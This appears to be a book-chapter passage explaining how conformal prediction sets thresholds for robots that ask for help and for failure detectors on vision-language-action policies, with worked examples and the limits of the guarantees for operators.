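A model that predicts a robot's errors usually outputs a score, and someone has to decide which score is high enough to stop the robot. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses past cases to set this threshold so that a chosen error rate holds on average. It works with any score, even a badly calibrated one, and engineers don't need to know how the software produced the score. They can therefore use it on robots run by one large learned network, which has no separate layers to inspect.

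### From past cases to a threshold

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, believe they were the first to apply conformal prediction to robots that plan with a language model. Their system, KnowNo, is meant for instructions such as "place the bowl in the microwave" when the counter holds both a plastic bowl and a metal one. It works as follows:

1. Engineers collect past cases, each with an instruction and a description of the scene.
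2. For each case, the language model proposes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then assigns a confidence to each option.
3. The engineers label the correct option. The case's score is 1 minus the model's confidence in that option, so a high score means that the model gave the right answer little weight.
4. The engineers sort the scores and take one near the top as the threshold, *q*.
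5. In a new case, the software keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − *q*. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

With *N* past cases and an error allowance of ε, the threshold is the *k*th smallest score, where *k* is (*N* + 1)(1 − ε) rounded up. For 99 cases and an allowance of 10 per cent, *k* is 100 × 0.9, or 90. If the 90th smallest score is 0.72, the software keeps options with a confidence of at least 1 − 0.72, or 0.28. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, both remain and the robot asks for help. If it gives the plastic bowl 0.80, only that option remains and the robot acts.

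If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked. There is therefore at least a 90 per cent chance that it is no higher than the 90th smallest of the old scores, in which case the software keeps the correct option. This holds even if the model's confidences are inaccurate. A poor model produces higher scores and so a higher threshold, which means that more options remain and the robot asks for help more often.

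### An average over similar cases

The 90 per cent is an average over both the new cases and the possible sets of past cases. With 99 past cases, about one set in a hundred would keep the correct option less than 82 per cent of the time. Ren and colleagues therefore use 400 cases and a stricter threshold, to be 99 per cent sure of reaching the target with the set they have. Labelling 400 cases took them about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones.

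The guarantee applies to the average across situations, not to each situation separately. Suppose the software keeps the correct option for 99 per cent of clear instructions but only 54 per cent of ambiguous ones. If one instruction in five is ambiguous, the average is 90 per cent and the guarantee holds, but the robot is unreliable where an operator would most want help. As with the gravel and sand crossings, the average would fall in a household where a larger share of instructions were ambiguous.

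Tasks with several steps need a further adjustment, because a 10 per cent error rate at each of five steps would leave an error in about 41 per cent of tasks. KnowNo therefore scores a whole task by the step at which the model assigned the lowest confidence to the correct option.

### How often KnowNo needed help

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on real robots in two settings. In one, an arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, but the language model had been told only some of them. The target was 75 per cent correct plans. In the other, a mobile robot in an office kitchen picked up objects and put them in a drawer or the right bin, with a target of 85 per cent. The researchers compared KnowNo with a simpler rule that adds up the model's confidences, starting from the highest, until the total passes a set level. They tuned that rule in simulation to produce as many correct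 plans as KnowNo.

| Setting and method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Steps at which the robot asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| Sorting, simpler rule | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| Sorting, no help | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, simpler rule | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo met both targets and asked for help less often than the simpler rule, but it still needed at least one answer from a person in 92 per cent of sorting trials. The language models are several years old, and a better one would probably ask less. When the researchers substituted a model biased towards certain answer letters, the share of correct plans stayed at 87 per cent, but the robot needed help in 86 per cent of cases.

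In the kitchen, 87 per cent of plans were correct, but the robot completed only 76 per cent of tasks. The guarantee covers the choice of plan, on the assumption that the scene is described correctly and the robot can carry out the plan. An operator who took the guaranteed 85 per cent as the chance of finding the can in the recycling bin would therefore be too optimistic.

It also assumes that the person answers correctly, which Waymo's assistant in Austin did not do. If people gave a wrong answer one time in twenty, the kitchen robot's rate of correct plans could fall by about three percentage points. Ren and colleagues leave human error to future work. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024) extends the rule to teams of robots, with a guarantee for the whole mission. That guarantee also depends on the robots getting suitable help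 whenever several options remain.

### Predicting whether a robot will reach a target

KnowNo decides before each step whether to ask for help. *Will My Robot Achieve My Goals?* (Guyer and Dietterich, 2022) describes a system that instead estimates, throughout a task, how likely the final result is to fall within a range set by the user, such as a range of total reward. The user also sets a minimum probability, and the system alerts them if the estimate drops below it. Guyer and Dietterich call this an "autonomy contract", and it is meant to warn the user while there is still time to send reinforcements or raise a budget.

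Conformal prediction normally starts with a probability and produces a range of results, but Guyer and Dietterich use it to find the probability of a given range. Their method uses a learned model to predict how likely each possible result is from the current situation, then corrects the model's probabilities using past runs. Suppose the model gives a robot a 95 per cent chance of delivering a parcel within 30 minutes. If only 88 of 99 past deliveries finished within the times that the model had given them a 95 per cent chance of meeting, the corrected estimate is about 88 per cent.

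They tested the method in two simulations, a small battle in the game StarCraft 2 and a river network with invasive trees, running each 10,000 times. On average, the predicted probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 1.3 percentage points in the game and 0.4 points on the river. That is accurate enough to tell a 60 per cent chance from an 80 per cent one. But the paper's example of a contract sets a minimum probability of 99 per cent, which allows a 1 per cent chance of failure, less than the average error in the game.

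The guarantee again holds on average, and it applies to one moment at a time. A robot that checks its estimate 50 times during a task has 50 chances to raise a false alarm.

### One network from camera to motor

Guyer and Dietterich's method needs only recorded situations and results, whereas Israelsen and colleagues compute the doughnut truck's self-confidence scores using a planner's explicit model and solver. This difference matters for vision-language-action models (VLAs), a newer kind of robot software in which one large network takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements.

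A VLA still simplifies the world, but nobody wrote its simplifications down. Ingenuity's team could name the flat-ground assumption and simulate its effects, and investigators in Tempe could find the rule that discarded a pedestrian's tracking history. A VLA has no terrain label, position estimate or predicted path for an engineer to check, and no stated assumption to pass on to an operator. Engineers can, however, describe how the network is used. According to *FailureSpot* (2026), the VLA π0 predicts 50 movements at a time and executes the first five before it plans again. An operator who knows this can work out how quickly the robot could react to a falling cup, but not whether it will recognise the cup.

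Engineers can also report success rates, which *SAFE* (2025) puts at 80 to 90 per cent on tasks the models had trained on and 30 to 60 per cent on new ones. These averages do not show which new tasks will fail. A robot can also fail at even one task in many ways. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a learned policy for putting a square nut on a peg sometimes failed to pick up the nut, dropped it early or late, or left it tilted on the peg.

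### Detectors that watch for failure

Researchers have responded with failure detectors, which monitor a learned policy as it runs and raise an alarm when a score crosses a threshold. FAIL-Detect, a method by Xu and colleagues, trains only on successful runs because nobody can collect examples of every failure. Its best-performing score measures how unfamiliar the robot's current observations are. A network learns to turn observations from successful runs into random noise with a known spread. The score is the sum of the squares of the network's output values, which tend to be too large for that spread when the observations are unfamiliar.

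The threshold changes during the task, since folding a towel looks less predictable at some moments than at others. Conformal prediction sets it from successful runs:

1. The software averages the scores of some successful runs at each moment.
2. It measures how far each of the other successful runs departs from that average at its worst moment.
3. It sets the threshold high enough above the average that, for example, 95 per cent of successful runs should stay below it from start to finish.

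This avoids the problem of 50 separate checks, because the limit covers the whole run. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), which uses the same kind of threshold, states that if new successful runs are like the calibration runs, at most the chosen share of them will trigger an alarm. This guarantee does not cover missed failures, so a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it.

Xu and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. Guessing gives 50 per cent. With the best-performing score chosen for each task, FAIL-Detect averaged about 76 per cent in simulation and 74 per cent on two-armed robots that folded a towel or cleaned up a spill. A detector that flagged 5 per cent of successes would reach 76 per cent by catching 57 per cent of failures. Choosing the score after seeing the results overstates how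 well the method would work on a new task, where an engineer would have to choose beforehand.

On average, the best alarms came before a successful run would have ended. A competing method, STAC, checks whether successive plans agree, and it usually raised its alarms later than that. It also needed 256 predicted action sequences at each step, which took 1.45 seconds, compared with about 0.04 seconds for FAIL-Detect's best score.

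SAFE uses a VLA's internal activations to detect failure. When some of these models failed, their activations moved into a similar region whatever the task. SAFE trains a small network on successful and failed runs to turn the activations into a failure score, which the network computes in less than a millisecond. In one simulator, successful runs stopped early and failed ones continued to the time limit, so a detector could have scored perfectly just from how long each run lasted. To prevent this, SAFE had to compare all runs of a task at the same length.

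The researchers measured how often a detector scored a failed run higher than a successful one, where chance would give 50 per cent. In simulation, the better version of SAFE averaged 81 per cent on tasks in its training data and 78 per cent on new ones, about four points above the best alternative. On a real arm with 13 tasks, from pressing a button to unfolding a cloth, no detector exceeded 64 per cent on new tasks. The researchers suspect that the real tasks were too varied for their failures to have much in common.

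In simulation, SAFE could raise some alarms early in a run, potentially before the point where a person judged that failure had begun. In the published examples from the real arm, the alarm came after the robot had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper. These later alarms detected failures rather than predicting them, though they could still save time or prevent further damage.

Warning times from different papers may not be comparable. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) averages the detection time only over the failures that a monitor catches, while SAFE counts a missed failure as detected at the end of the run. If a monitor caught one failure in ten, each a fifth of the way through the run, its average detection time would be 20 per cent of the run by the first definition and 92 per cent by the second.

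### New tasks and changed surroundings

The guarantee on false alarms depends on new runs resembling the calibration runs, which they often won't for a robot meant for many tasks. SAFE set thresholds on familiar tasks and tested them on new ones. In three of five sets of tests, false alarms exceeded the chosen level.

Xu and colleagues tested failure detectors in changed surroundings. In simulation, they moved a camera up by 10 centimetres mid-run, and the detectors' original thresholds still worked well. On the real robots, they began runs with a crumpled towel beside an unfamiliar blue spatula, or replaced the usual white or grey cleaning cloth with a green one. Most detectors got worse, and some flagged almost every run, including the successes. The researchers point out that many of these successes were slow or jerky and perhaps deserved an alarm. Counting them as failures is reasonable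 if the operator cares about smooth movement, but it changes the definition of failure after the test.

Xu and colleagues addressed this by setting a new threshold from successful runs in the changed surroundings, which improved the results. But the robot must first succeed there several times without a reliable detector, and someone must notice that the surroundings have changed. An operator might notice a green cloth but probably not a slightly different camera angle. They also suggest, but did not test, adjusting the permitted rate of false alarms as the robot works.

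*SAFECAST* (2026) addresses the problem in advance. It builds on SAFE and uses contrast sets both to train the detector and to set its threshold. The term usually means groups of similar cases with different outcomes. Such cases can train a detector to ignore irrelevant differences, such as the colour of a cloth, but they can prepare it only for the kinds of change the engineers thought to include.

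Frequent false alarms are easier to notice than missed failures. If the robot in the riverbed had carried a detector calibrated on gravel, the sand might have resembled gravel closely enough to keep the score low, and no alarm would have sounded while the wheels slipped. This would not have broken the guarantee, which never covered missed failures.

### What an operator can learn from an alarm

An alarm is useful only if someone can still do something about the failure. In an invented example, a robot makes 1,000 runs, of which 100 would fail without intervention. With a permitted false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, its detector catches 60 of the failures and also flags 90 of the 900 successes. Checking an alarm takes the operator one minute, and preventing a failure saves five. If only half of the 60 failures can still be prevented, the operator saves 150 minutes but spends 150 minutes checking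 alarms. *RESCUE* (2026) argues on similar grounds that researchers should evaluate monitors together with the interventions they trigger. It returns the robot and its policy to saved points in a run and compares the burden of each possible intervention.

To choose an intervention, the operator also needs to know what is going wrong. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) describes a detector that classifies failures by type. On a real robot, it was right 54 to 57 per cent of the time on familiar tasks, where guessing would give 20 per cent. On new tasks it was right 16 to 22 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. In simulation, it was right 20 to 30 per cent of the time on new tasks, where guessing would give 14 per cent. For now, such a label cannot replace the explanation that separate layers might have provided,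 especially on unfamiliar tasks.

SAFE and the studies by Ren, Guyer and Xu and their colleagues did not measure what operators understood from a robot's question or alarm. Ren and colleagues assumed that people would answer the robot's questions faithfully. Xu and colleagues checked whether their alarms matched human intuition by comparing examples with visible events, such as a hammer slipping during a hand-over. This shows that an observer could make sense of some alarms afterwards, but not that an operator would know what to do when one sounded. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend testing such signals with the intended users and surroundings. They note that a robot's hesitation can mean caution, replanning or failure, so a robot that stops after an alarm may leave a bystander unsure why.

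In the example of 1,000 runs, only 60 of the 150 alarms, or 40 per cent, would be real. SAFE's paper describes an alarm at a permitted false-alarm rate of α as declaring failure with "nominal confidence" 1 − α. That would be 90 per cent in this example, which an operator could easily misread as the share of alarms that are real.
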